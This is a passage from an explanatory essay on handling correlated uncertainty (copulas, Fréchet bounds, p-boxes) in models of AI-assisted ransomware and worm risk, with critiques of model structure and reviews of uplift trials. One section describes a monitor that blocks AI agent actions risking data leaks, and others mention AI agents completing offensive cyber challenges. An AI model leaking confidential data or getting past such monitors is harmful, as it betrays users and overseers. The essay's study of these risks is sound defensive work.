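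The analogy is incomplete. Two identical valves have the same failure rate, so estimates of their failure rates are perfectly correlated. The probability of running malicious code and the number of criminal groups are different quantities, and an expert could be right about one and wrong about the other. The nuclear argument is therefore a good reason to expect a positive correlation between such estimates, but it does not show how strong that correlation is.

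However, the exemption that nuclear analysts often use is hard to apply here. Cut sets with correlated events may account for only a small part of a power plant's risk, but all the estimated damage in the ransomware model comes from multiplying groups, attempts, success and cost together. If two fully correlated lognormal factors determine an entire result, sampling them separately understates its mean by more than 10% once the error factor exceeds about 1.7. The range that SaferAI's researchers give for running malicious code without AI, from 20% to 90% around a best guess of 50%, is roughly that wide on the upper side. The lognormal formula is only a rough guide because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the ransomware model also contains more than two factors that may be correlated.

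Mapping error also affects totals across scenarios. For nine scenarios with equal standard deviations, the standard deviation of the total is three times that of one scenario if the errors are independent, and nine times if one misreading of the benchmarks causes them all. The mean is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at the mean would not notice the difference.

### Adding the mapping error to the model

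One remedy is to represent the mapping error as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that influences several quantities in the model. In a Bayesian network it would be another parent node. Let M describe how far a benchmark understates or overstates real hacking ability, with 0 meaning that the expert has judged it correctly. Each run of the simulation then has four steps:

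1. Draw M once from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. For each factor i, draw a separate error eᵢ from the same kind of distribution and calculate zᵢ = aᵢM + √(1 − aᵢ²) × eᵢ.
3. Convert zᵢ to a percentile, and take the value at that percentile of the expert's distribution for the factor.
4. Put the values into the risk formula as usual.

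The weight aᵢ controls how strongly the mapping error affects factor i, from 0, where it has no effect, to 1, where it alone determines the factor's value. The square root keeps the spread of zᵢ constant, so the expert's range for each factor does not change. The correlation between zᵢ and zⱼ is aᵢ × aⱼ.

Suppose the weight is 0.8 for running malicious code, 0.7 for gaining administrator rights and 0.2 for the number of criminal groups. The first two estimates have a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and correlations of 0.16 and 0.14 with the number of groups. In a run where M is 1 and the separate error for running code is −0.5, z is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the computer uses the 69th percentile of the expert's range. M also raises the administrator-rights estimate in that run.

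The ransomware model would probably need separate but correlated mapping errors for the two benchmarks, because some reasons for misjudging Cybench, such as the absence of a security team, also apply to BountyBench.

This method redistributes the uncertainty that the experts expressed. If their ranges do not include the possibility that the benchmark is misleading, the analyst must also widen those ranges. Drawing M around 0 does not correct a known bias, so an analyst with good evidence that experts overrate Cybench should lower the estimates as well as link them.

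As with any parent node, evidence about one factor can then change the estimates for the others. Murray and colleagues say one of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI saturates BountyBench, and they expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to see. If no such rise appeared, an analyst could conclude that experts had probably overrated BountyBench, and lower the estimates for breaking in and running code as well. This conclusion would be tentative, because criminals might have other reasons not to attack more often. In a model with independent errors, the same evidence would change only the estimate for the number of attempts.

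### Reordering the draws

In 1982 the statisticians Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published a method that uses rank correlation and does not require the analyst to name a shared cause. Rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree in order. A rank correlation of 1 means the highest value of one factor comes with the highest value of the other, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. A value of 0 means high values of one factor show no tendency to come with high values of the other.

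The computer first draws values for each factor separately and puts them in a table with one row per run and one column per factor. It then fills a second table of the same size with scores from a normal distribution and transforms the scores so that the columns have the correlations the analyst wants. Finally, it reorders each column of the first table to match the ranking of the scores in the same column of the second. If a factor's score in row 12 is the third highest in its column, the third-highest draw for that factor moves to row 12.

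An example with five runs and two attack steps shows the effect. It leaves the first column alone and rearranges only the second:

| Run | Success at step A | Success at step B, as drawn | Success at step B, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The rank correlation between the two steps rises from 0 to 0.8, and the average probability that both succeed rises from 0.20 to 0.23. Step B still has the same five values, so its own distribution is unchanged. An analyst can therefore add the method to an existing simulation without asking experts to revise their ranges.

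The method needs a target correlation for every pair of factors, and the targets must be consistent. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C cannot be uncorrelated. Experts who estimate 45 correlations separately may well give an inconsistent set. Software can find the nearest consistent set, but it uses figures that no expert gave.

### Copulas

A copula describes how factors move together separately from the distribution of each factor. The mathematical basis is Sklar's theorem, which Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, states for any number of variables. For two factors it is

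F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)).

Here F(x, y) is the probability that the first factor is at most x and the second at most y, F₁ and F₂ are the distributions of the separate factors, and C is the copula. A simulation draws a linked pair of percentiles from the copula, then looks up the value at each percentile in that factor's own distribution.

Perrier proposes using copulas to model industrial processes in which AI takes over one or more stages. The example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and sends them to customers. When AI replaces people at one stage, the analyst changes the distribution for that stage and may also need to change the copula, because AI can alter the dependence between failures at different stages. Dependence could also change in cybercrime if many groups began to rely on the same AI system.

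The latent-variable method described above produces a Gaussian copula because its linked percentiles come from normal distributions. The Iman-Conover method with normal scores produces approximately the same copula. Choosing a copula directly gives the analyst more freedom. Perrier lists the t, Clayton and Gumbel copulas as alternatives to the Gaussian.

These copulas differ mainly in how often extreme values occur together. If the first factor is above its 99th percentile, the chance that the second is also above its 99th percentile depends on the copula. Statisticians call the limit of this chance, as the percentile approaches 100, upper tail dependence. For a Gaussian copula the limit is zero unless the correlation is perfect. The Gumbel copula has upper tail dependence, and the Clayton copula has lower tail dependence, the equivalent for very low values. The t copula has both, because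 it multiplies all the normal draws in a run by one shared random number, which sometimes makes them all extreme.

The following comparison uses a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 and a Gumbel copula with the same overall strength of dependence. In two thirds of random pairs of runs under either copula, the run with the higher value for the first factor also has the higher value for the second.

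| If the first factor is above its | Independent | Gaussian | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 5% | 24% | 44% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 13% | 42% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.1% | 5% | 41% |

Each entry is the probability that the second factor is above the same percentile of its own distribution. The Gaussian copula approaches independence further into the tail, while the Gumbel copula hardly changes.

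In the ransomware model, SaferAI's researchers found that the human experts' distribution for total risk became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI capability increased, and that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. A small number of very bad runs therefore contributed much of the average. That average could change considerably depending on whether high values for several factors occur in the same runs.

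Upper tail dependence is plausible. An AI system that helps with separate tasks may improve some steps of an attack and not others, but if experts have failed to foresee that AI can carry out an entire attack without a skilled human, many of their estimates could be far too low at once. This is a conjecture, and the opposite is also conceivable, for example if money laundering limits the number of attacks however good the AI becomes.

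### Asking experts about dependence

Few cybersecurity experts think in correlation coefficients, but they can answer questions about what they would believe if they learned something new. An interviewer might ask: "Suppose the true success rate for breaking in is above your middle estimate. How likely is it that the rate for running malicious code is also above your middle estimate?" An answer of 50% implies no correlation. Under a Gaussian copula with correlation ρ, the answer should be

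1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

so an answer of two thirds implies a correlation of 0.5.

In the latent-variable method, the interviewer asks the expert to suppose that the benchmark understates real hacking ability by so much that the expert would have given a larger gap only a 5% chance. The expert then gives a new middle estimate for each factor. If the new estimate for running malicious code is at the 90th percentile of the old range, that factor's weight is 1.28/1.645, or about 0.78, because 1.28 and 1.645 are the 90th and 95th percentiles of a standard normal distribution. If the estimate for the size of the ransom hardly moves, its weight is close to 0.

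Each method requires different information for ten factors:

| Method | What experts supply besides the usual ranges |
|---|---|
| One latent variable | 10 weights |
| Iman-Conover | 45 rank correlations |
| Gaussian copula | 45 correlations, or fewer with a simplified structure |
| t copula | The same, and one figure for the strength of the tails |
| Simple Gumbel or Clayton copula | One figure for all the factors |

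The last option needs little input but makes every pair of factors equally dependent, which is implausible for a model that includes both the success of a software exploit and the size of a ransom. One latent variable seems the best compromise for the ransomware model, because the experts can discuss a recognisable cause and have only a modest number of extra questions to answer.

To choose between copulas, the interviewer also has to ask about extremes, such as how likely one factor is to be in its top 5% if another is. The answers may be poor, because an expert would have to distinguish between 24% and 44% for a situation that has never occurred, and later observations are unlikely to show which figure was better.

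### Can a bad copula be worse than none?

Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas as one way to handle dependence in AI risk models, but warn that the right one can be difficult to select. Critics can add that a team adopting a Gaussian copula because the software offers it may claim to have accounted for correlation, and readers may then stop asking about it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used the Gaussian copula to value bundles of loans, and gave too little weight to the chance that very many borrowers would default together.

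Defenders reply that independence is also a copula, C(u, v) = uv, where u and v are the percentiles of the two factors. The complaint that nobody has enough data to justify a Gaussian copula therefore applies equally to independence.

The comparison above gives the reply some support. If the Gumbel copula is correct, the chance of a joint extreme at the 95th percentile is 44%. The Gaussian copula gives 24%, which is a serious error, but independence gives 5%, which is further off. For factors that a single misreading of a benchmark could push in the same direction, a moderate positive correlation is easier to defend than zero. The reply is weaker when the direction of the correlation is uncertain. Better AI may help defenders as well as attackers, as Touzet and colleagues note, so a model that included both could contain factors that partly offset each other. Imposing a positive correlation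 on all of them would then exaggerate the risk.

The danger of false confidence depends mostly on how a team reports its results. If the team publishes one figure from one copula, it invites readers to trust a choice it cannot justify. Publishing the results under independence, a Gaussian copula and a copula with upper tail dependence lets readers see whether the choice matters. This comparison requires no answers from the experts beyond those needed to set the overall strength of the correlation.

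## The view that unknown dependence should be bounded

Two factors could move together in infinitely many ways, and three copulas represent only three of them. An analyst who picks one without knowing which is right, even independence, adds information that the evidence does not contain. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) call unjustified independence "wishful thinking". They propose that analysts by default assume nothing about dependence, calculate the lowest and highest results that the factors' separate probabilities allow, and narrow that range only when there is evidence to justify it.

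The Reactor Safety Study also started from two extremes, but its analysts then used the geometric mean of the two, whereas Ferson and colleagues would report the range.

### Fréchet bounds

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 how far dependence can move the probability of a combined event. If A has probability a and B has probability b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

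max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

The upper limit for AND is the same as in the Reactor Safety Study. The lower limit is above zero only if a and b add up to more than 1. For example, events with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 must occur together at least 30% of the time, because the sum of their probabilities exceeds 1 by 0.3.

Consider two attack steps, each of which would work against 40% of businesses:

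| What the analyst knows about dependence | Both steps work | At least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| It is not negative | 0.16 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.64 |
| The steps are independent | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Both steps work against 40% of businesses if the same businesses are open to both, and against none if every business open to one is protected against the other. Both ends of the range are therefore possible, and tightening the bounds requires more information. If success at one step is known never to make success at the other less likely, the lower bound rises to 0.16. This assumption is often reasonable for cyberattacks, since a weakly defended business tends to be weak in several ways.

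For a longer chain of steps, the probability that all succeed is at most the smallest of their individual probabilities. If the baseline values for the five AI-dependent steps in the ransomware model were overall success rates, and the dependence between the steps were unknown, the probability that all five succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Multiplying the values gives 11%.

### Conditional probabilities and the remaining uncertainty

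The ransomware figures, however, are meant to be conditional on success at the previous step. A product of correct conditional probabilities already accounts for the dependence between the steps, so it needs no Fréchet bound. In the example with two steps, the range from 0 to 0.4 covers every value of P(B given A) from 0 to 1. If an expert puts that probability at 0.7, the joint probability is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and using the full range instead would discard the expert's estimate.

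The bounds are relevant if the answers were actually overall averages, as some of the language model's estimates may have been. They can also help with uncertainty about the conditional probabilities. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) separates "lower-level" dependence, between events, from "upper-level" dependence, between the uncertain values of their probabilities. Good conditional estimates account for lower-level dependence but not upper-level dependence, which includes state-of-knowledge correlation. The analyst has to work with whole distributions to bound the effect of upper-level dependence.

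### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, consists of an upper and a lower limit on a cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the probability that a quantity is at or below each value. An analyst might say only that there are between one and 40 criminal groups, and that the number is as likely to be above 10 as below it. The probability of five or fewer groups could then be anywhere from 0 to 50%, as could the probability of more than 20, and the mean could be anywhere from 5.5 to 25. A p-box includes every curve within its limits, whereas a simulation normally requires the analyst to choose one.

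P-boxes and unknown dependence can each occur without the other. This invented example uses exact distributions, so only the dependence is unknown. The number of successful attacks in a year is 10, 20, 30 or 40, and the damage per attack is $1, $2, $3 or $4 million. The values in each list are equally likely. The analyst wants the mean annual damage and the chance that a year's damage reaches $80 million.

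The probabilities of the 16 combinations of attacks and damage are unknown, but they must add up to one quarter for each number of attacks and for each level of damage. A computer can search all the assignments that satisfy these conditions for the ones that give the highest and lowest answers.

| Assumption about dependence | Mean annual damage | Chance of at least $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | $62.5 million | 37.5% |
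| The two always rise together | $75 million | 50% |
| Positive, but otherwise unknown | $62.5 to $75 million | 25% to 62.5% |
| None | $50 to $75 million | 0 to 75% |

"Positive" here has the strict meaning that, for any pair of cut-offs, both factors are at or below their cut-offs at least as often as they would be if independent.

*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends this kind of search to factors described by p-boxes. The method divides each factor's probability scale into slices and finds the range of values each slice could contain. It then calculates the lowest and highest output for every combination of slices, and searches for the assignments of probability that give the widest limits. It works for any model a computer can run, even one too complicated to write as a formula. In Iskandar's illustrative decision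 model, ignoring or simplifying the dependence made the range of plausible outcomes look narrower.

### The highest mean and the worst tail

The mean of a product of positive factors is greatest when all the factors rise together. To see why, take two equally likely runs of a simulation in which the first factor has the values x₁ and x₂, with x₁ smaller, and the second has y₁ and y₂, with y₁ smaller. Pairing low with low and high with high changes the sum of the two products by

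(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) − (x₁y₂ + x₂y₁) = (x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁),

which is positive. Every swap that puts a pair of runs in matching order therefore raises the mean, until no mismatched pair is left. The same reasoning works for more than two positive factors.

This gives an analyst an easy way to calculate an upper limit on the mean. In each run, the computer draws one percentile and uses it for every factor, so a run at the 90th percentile for the number of criminal groups is also at the 90th percentile for attempts, success and damage. No other form of dependence between the same distributions can produce a higher mean. Ferson and colleagues apply this method to a formula with four uncertain inputs, reversing the percentile for an input that lowers the result as it increases. Compared with independent draws, the mean rises from 3.1 to 4.9 and the standard deviation from 2.4 to 7.7.

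The same simulation can understate the worst-case probability of reaching a given loss. In the example above, total damage reaches at least $80 million half the time if the number of attacks and the damage per attack always rise together. It reaches that level three quarters of the time if 10 attacks go with $1 million each, 20 with $4 million, 30 with $3 million and 40 with $2 million, even though the mean is only $65 million and the correlation between the two factors is just 0.2.

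An analyst who tested correlations of −1, 0 and 1 would therefore miss the worst case for this threshold. *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models* (Ferson and Hajagos, 2006) makes the general point that testing even the two extreme correlations cannot reveal the full range of results, because many patterns of dependence can have the same correlation.

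### A test with AI agents

An AI agent that handles files and sends messages might leak confidential data. A monitor can check each action beforehand and block those that are too risky, but it often has to rely on uncertain facts, such as a classifier's estimate that a document contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that calculates the highest leak probability compatible with those facts and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set limit.

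In their main example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with another and emails the result to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. The second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. The first file leaks only if it is sensitive and the redaction fails, so the Fréchet upper limit is 0.1 for a leak from that file and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 for a leak from either file. If the events are assumed independent, the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.272. A company that blocks anything with a leak probability of 30% or more would therefore block this email only if it used the upper limit.

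The gap can be much larger under AND gates. An agent might run the same redaction tool twice on one file to be safe. If the tool fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, the chance that both runs fail is 1%. But a tool that misses a name on the first pass will probably miss it on the second, so the true chance may be close to 10%.

An exact worst-case calculation becomes too slow as the number of facts grows, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues track probabilities only for single facts and pairs of facts. This shortcut can overstate the worst case but never understate it.

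They compared it with a Monte Carlo simulation that assumes independence, using 197 command sequences from a benchmark called Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 records of agent behaviour from another, ATBench. They generated the uncertain probabilities at random and left out tasks too complex for an exact calculation, which served as the correct answer. The Monte Carlo results for Intercode were:

| Limit on leak probability | Risky actions missed, probabilities drawn from their ranges | Risky actions missed, probabilities at the top of their ranges | Needless blocks, as a share of all blocks, when files are positively correlated |
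|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 4% | 39% |
| 50% | 30% | 17% | 17% |
| 80% | 36% | 6% | 15% |

An action counts as risky here if its worst-case leak probability is above the limit. The first two columns show results without any assumptions about dependence. In these results, the simulation understated the worst case, and on ATBench it missed between 8% and 21% of risky actions. The new method missed none on either benchmark, and at most about 2% of its blocks were unnecessary.

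The independence assumption seems to explain only part of why the simulation at first missed 30% to 40% of risky actions. That version drew each uncertain probability from anywhere in its range, although the worst case depends on the highest value. A later test that used the highest values missed far fewer risky actions.

The last column shows the opposite error, with the simulation blocking too much. Here the researchers specified that all the input files were positively correlated and that redactions failed independently. Merging is an OR gate, because a merged file is sensitive if any of its sources is, so assuming the files were independent overstated the worst case. The researchers took "positively correlated" to rule out independence. If they had meant only that the correlation was not negative, independence would have been permitted, and the worst case could not have been lower than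 the simulation's answer.

The results are good evidence that assuming independence is a poor substitute for calculating the worst case, and that the error can be in either direction. They are weaker evidence about real leaks, because the correct answers were themselves worst cases, calculated from random probabilities. An action that the simulation missed would not necessarily have leaked anything.

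### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

A range of 0 to 50% for the probability that a ransomware attack succeeds would not help a regulator much, and wide ranges are common. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the probability that the result is sensitive lies between 5% and 100%. A monitor would block everything if its upper limit reached 1, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can drift towards 1 over a long series of actions, even when all the initial probabilities are small.

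One reply, which Ferson and colleagues quote from the researcher Robert Williamson, is that loose bounds show "the danger, even in simple problems, of assuming independence". On this view, the uncertainty already existed, and reporting a single figure obscured it. That is a fair defence of the calculation but doesn't help someone who has to make a decision.

Partial knowledge of dependence can narrow the range a great deal, as Ferson and colleagues show with a fault tree for a pressure tank that might burst while a pump fills it. The tank bursts if it is defective, if a particular relay fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with any of three other parts. If these failures are independent, the probability is 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system runs. With no assumptions about dependence, the range is 3 to 14 in 100,000. The range shrinks to almost exactly 3.5 in 100,000 if the analyst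 knows how some of the parts are related, including a weak correlation between the pressure switch and the three parts that back it up, even if the analyst knows nothing about how the relay is related to them.

If the analyst knows everything except the correlation for the pressure switch, the range is 3.5 to 13.5 in 100,000, nearly as wide as with no knowledge. Most of the width therefore comes from that one correlation, and an engineer can investigate it instead of all of them. Ferson and colleagues welcome the fact that a result too uncertain to support a decision gives people a reason to collect more evidence.

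A wide range can also be enough for a decision. If the operator would accept a burst probability of 20 in 100,000, the tank passes however dependent the failures are. If the operator would accept only 10 in 100,000, the tank passes if the failures are independent but might not if they are dependent, so the operator knows to investigate the pressure switch before relying on it.

But partial knowledge does not always narrow the range much. Ferson and colleagues add two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25. If the numbers are independent, the chance that their sum is below 14 is about 12%. If the analyst knows only that their correlation is exactly zero, that chance could be as high as 40%. Knowing the correlation barely narrowed the range in the tails, which often matter most in risk assessment. Knowing that the dependence was positive also helped least there.

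An upper limit on mean damage in the ransomware model takes one extra simulation and no further answers from the experts. If the factors tend to rise together, the existing simulation, which draws each factor separately, gives the lower limit. Bounds on the 95th percentile of damage would probably be very wide with ten uncertain factors, unless the analyst could justify specific assumptions for most of them. Both kinds of bound depend on the experts' individual ranges, so even the upper limit on the mean may be too low if all the experts have underestimated what AI can do.

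## The view that model structure matters more than correlation

Copulas and Fréchet bounds change how a risk model combines its factors, but not which factors it includes. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, criticised the choice of factors in SaferAI's cyberattack models in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He thought correlation may matter once a model includes every "crucial consideration", meaning anything that could massively change the final estimate by itself. A model that omits some of these can be badly wrong however well it handles dependence. Roger suspected that SaferAI would get better estimates by asking experts for the total damage directly.

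### Profits, defences and easy targets

Roger's main examples are responses to the attacks. If a kind of attack pays well, criminals put more effort into it. Companies that lose a lot of money improve their defences, and criminals run out of easy victims. Governments or AI companies might also intervene if damage rose sharply. AI might also make new kinds of attack possible.

The baseline figures for ransomware can show how much such responses might matter. Suppose that AI doubles the success rate, and that attackers and companies then react. The sizes of the reactions are invented:

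| Situation | Groups | Success rate | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 6.4% | $102 million |
| AI doubles the success rate | 10 | 12.8% | $205 million |
| Higher profits also double the number of groups | 20 | 12.8% | $410 million |
| Companies then improve their defences | 20 | 8% | $256 million |

The number of vulnerable businesses also limits how many attacks can succeed. Multiplying the baseline attempts by the success rate gives 128 successful attacks a year, so ten times as many attempts would give 1,280. But if only 500 businesses were vulnerable, and each fixed the weakness after a breach, the actual number could not exceed 500.

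SaferAI's models may already include part of the first effect. The experts estimated the number of groups separately for each level of AI ability, and some probably considered how profitable the attacks would become. But they did not know what success rate the simulation would draw, so a run with very successful attacks has no more attackers on average than other runs based on the same expert's estimates.

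Jakub Krys, who answered for SaferAI, agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they were static. Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem within a single attack, which can last for weeks while each side adapts to the other. Modellers could add feedback between attack and defence, but they would have more parameters to estimate. They could instead update static models often, or use agent-based modelling, which simulates the choices of individual attackers and defenders to show what overall pattern results.

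The list of attack steps may also be incomplete. SaferAI took its steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which has no entries for an AI agent that runs a whole operation and changes its plan without human help. Anthropic gave the highest possible risk score to an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. The campaign stood out because an AI agent coordinated the techniques. A model that estimates only how much AI helps with each step could miss the advantage of this coordination.

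### One total or many narrow questions

Krys doubted that experts would handle these complications better if asked for a single total. Participants in SaferAI's workshops had said that narrow questions were easier to reason about, and even then they often interpreted the same question differently. With a broad question, each expert might imagine a different attack, and nobody would know whether they disagreed about the risk or about the scenario.

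A single total also doesn't show where the risk comes from. Suppose AI raises the success rate of one attack step from 40% to 80%, and of another from 50% to 60%. The combined success rate becomes 2.4 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, the first step accounts for 79% of that increase and the second for 21%, so a defender might concentrate on the first. SaferAI does this kind of calculation with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For the AI of late 2025, it attributed most of the increase in attackers' success to gaining administrator rights and little to spreading through the network.

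However, this attribution depends on the structure that Roger criticised. If attackers' success draws in more criminals, part of the damage that the model attributes to the number of groups is due to the steps that made the attacks succeed.

Roger was not persuaded by the argument that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If they agree on every factor but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine. For example, two experts might both expect ten groups and a 10% success rate, but only one of them thinks that companies will soon adapt and halve the damage. SaferAI's formula gives the same total for both, so their disagreement doesn't appear in the results. Roger said this hides "the massive uncertainty in an organizer-chosen model" that most experts would reject.

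Krys replied that experts who disagree on a total may have different scenarios in mind. Krys also conceded that averaging over different interpretations might be useful, as averaging many people's guesses often is, and that SaferAI had not tested this. An interviewer could help separate the two explanations by giving every expert the same detailed scenario, asking for both the factors and the total, and asking each expert to explain any mismatch between them.

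Direct questions are practical on a fairly large scale. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how various AI abilities would change it.

### Does breaking up a question improve the answer?

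Krys cited the textbook *Uncertain Judgements*, which points to work by O'Hagan (1988), Wright and colleagues (1994) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996) as evidence that experts give better answers when they estimate the parts. Krys added that these works are old and may not apply to models like SaferAI's.

One reason for caution is that a judgement can be broken up in more than one way. Kleinmuntz and colleagues studied "conditioned assessment", in which a person estimates the probability of an event under each of several conditions and the analyst takes a weighted average. For example, an expert might estimate how often companies with good backups pay a ransom, and how often companies without them do. If half of companies have good backups, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the errors partly cancel and the average has a standard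 deviation of only about 7 points.

Multiplication has the opposite effect, because the errors accumulate. Suppose that an expert's estimate of each of four factors is typically wrong by a factor of two, in the sense that this is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the standard deviation of the product of n factors is

√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

times that of a single factor.

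| Correlation between the errors | Typical error in the product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 9 times |
| 1 | 16 times |

Suppose, therefore, that an expert's direct estimate of the total is typically wrong by a factor of six. The expert should use the four factors if the errors are independent, but should estimate the total directly if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The choice of method depends on the correlation, which Roger considered secondary.

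In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether people estimate more accurately when they break a problem into parts and multiply the results, using 280 people and ten estimation problems. Doing so improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme and very uncertain quantity, but often reduced it otherwise. Annual damage from AI-assisted ransomware is uncertain enough to resemble the problems where it helped. But the researchers could look up the answers to those problems, and nobody had an incentive to change them.

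### A survey that used both methods

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), published by GovAI, an AI policy research centre, is the closest recent comparison. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself. One worm, NotPetya, also destroyed data, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that it caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017.

They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, and asked the same people for both kinds of estimate. For the risk model, respondents estimated whether each of five classes of attacker could launch a data-destroying worm and whether anyone in that class would want to. Halstead and Righetti multiplied the two probabilities to get pᵢ for each class, and calculated

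P(at least one class attacks) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₅).

They then multiplied the result by their own estimate of the damage. Respondents also directly estimated the chance of a very large attack and the total damage in 2026.

The formula assumes that the classes act independently. If each of the five has a 10% chance of attacking, the formula gives a 41% chance of at least one attack. But if one AI breakthrough would lead all five to attack, and none would attack without it, the chance is 10%.

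The survey compared a world without further AI progress with one in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop "elite exploits" within three months. These are tools that can spread through widely used software without any action by its users. The median direct estimates were:

| | Experts, without and with this AI | Superforecasters, without and with this AI |
|---|---|---|
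| Chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage | 12% and 41% | 5% and 15% |
| Total damage from all such worms | $15 billion and $67 billion | $10 billion and $33 billion |

The totals without further AI progress are at least ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. They also fit poorly with the same people's estimates of the chance of a very large attack, from which Halstead and Righetti calculated expected damage of $2.4 billion for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. The totals also include smaller attacks, but the largest worms should cause most of the damage, so Halstead and Righetti considered the totals implausible and gave them less weight.

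Part of the reason may be how respondents arrived at the totals. They assigned a probability to each range of damage, and the survey team calculated an average that respondents could then change. The superforecasters' median probability of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion was 0.1%, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the average. Few people can distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Direct questions therefore have weaknesses too, although both sets of answers implied that AI would increase the risk about three to five times.

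In SaferAI's experience, narrow questions had made agreement easier. In the survey, however, experts, superforecasters and the researchers usually agreed on the risk model's total to within a factor of ten, but disagreed substantially about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. Agreement on a total may show only that people remember the same few attacks, and nobody can check forecasts about a hypothetical AI system. The survey is better evidence for asking about both the total and its components than for preferring either kind of question.

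Halstead and Righetti prefer simple models, partly because a model with more parameters is more likely to have correlated ones, which amplify its errors. They limited their risk model to the first major attack of the year because they found it too difficult to model how that attack might prompt companies to improve their defences or inspire imitators. Their model, which was designed to be simple and transparent, therefore left out the feedback that Roger wanted included.

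### Measuring uplift in a trial

Researchers could replace some expert estimates with measurements of how much AI helps people attack computers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "uplift" in this field usually means a change in human performance due to AI. That is narrower than uplift in a risk model, which also covers the number of attackers and the damage they cause.

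The research organisation RAND ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, and they attempted three complete attacks involving networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

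Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither were those in speed. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, which slowed some of them down.

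These results do not show that the AI was harmless. If novices made up half of the participants, there were about 39 in each group, and chance could easily produce a difference of 20 points between groups of that size. Rare successes are even harder to measure. If none of 78 people completes an attack, the true success rate could still be almost 4%. With the 2,000 attempts a year in the ransomware model, that rate would mean about 75 successful attacks a year.

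A risk model that used the trial's success rates would also have been badly out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in less than an hour, while the human participants had had up to eight hours. It needed only simple instructions and very little supervision, and the runs cost under $20 in total.

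Researchers can estimate the probabilities of attack steps more directly from a trial than from a benchmark. The same person attempts a whole sequence, so researchers can measure how often people who succeed at one step also succeed at the next. These are the conditional probabilities that SaferAI asked experts to guess. Researchers can also see whether AI strengthens or weakens the link between steps. But volunteers may differ from professional criminals, and a trial can't show how many groups will turn to ransomware, how often they will attack or how much a victim will pay.

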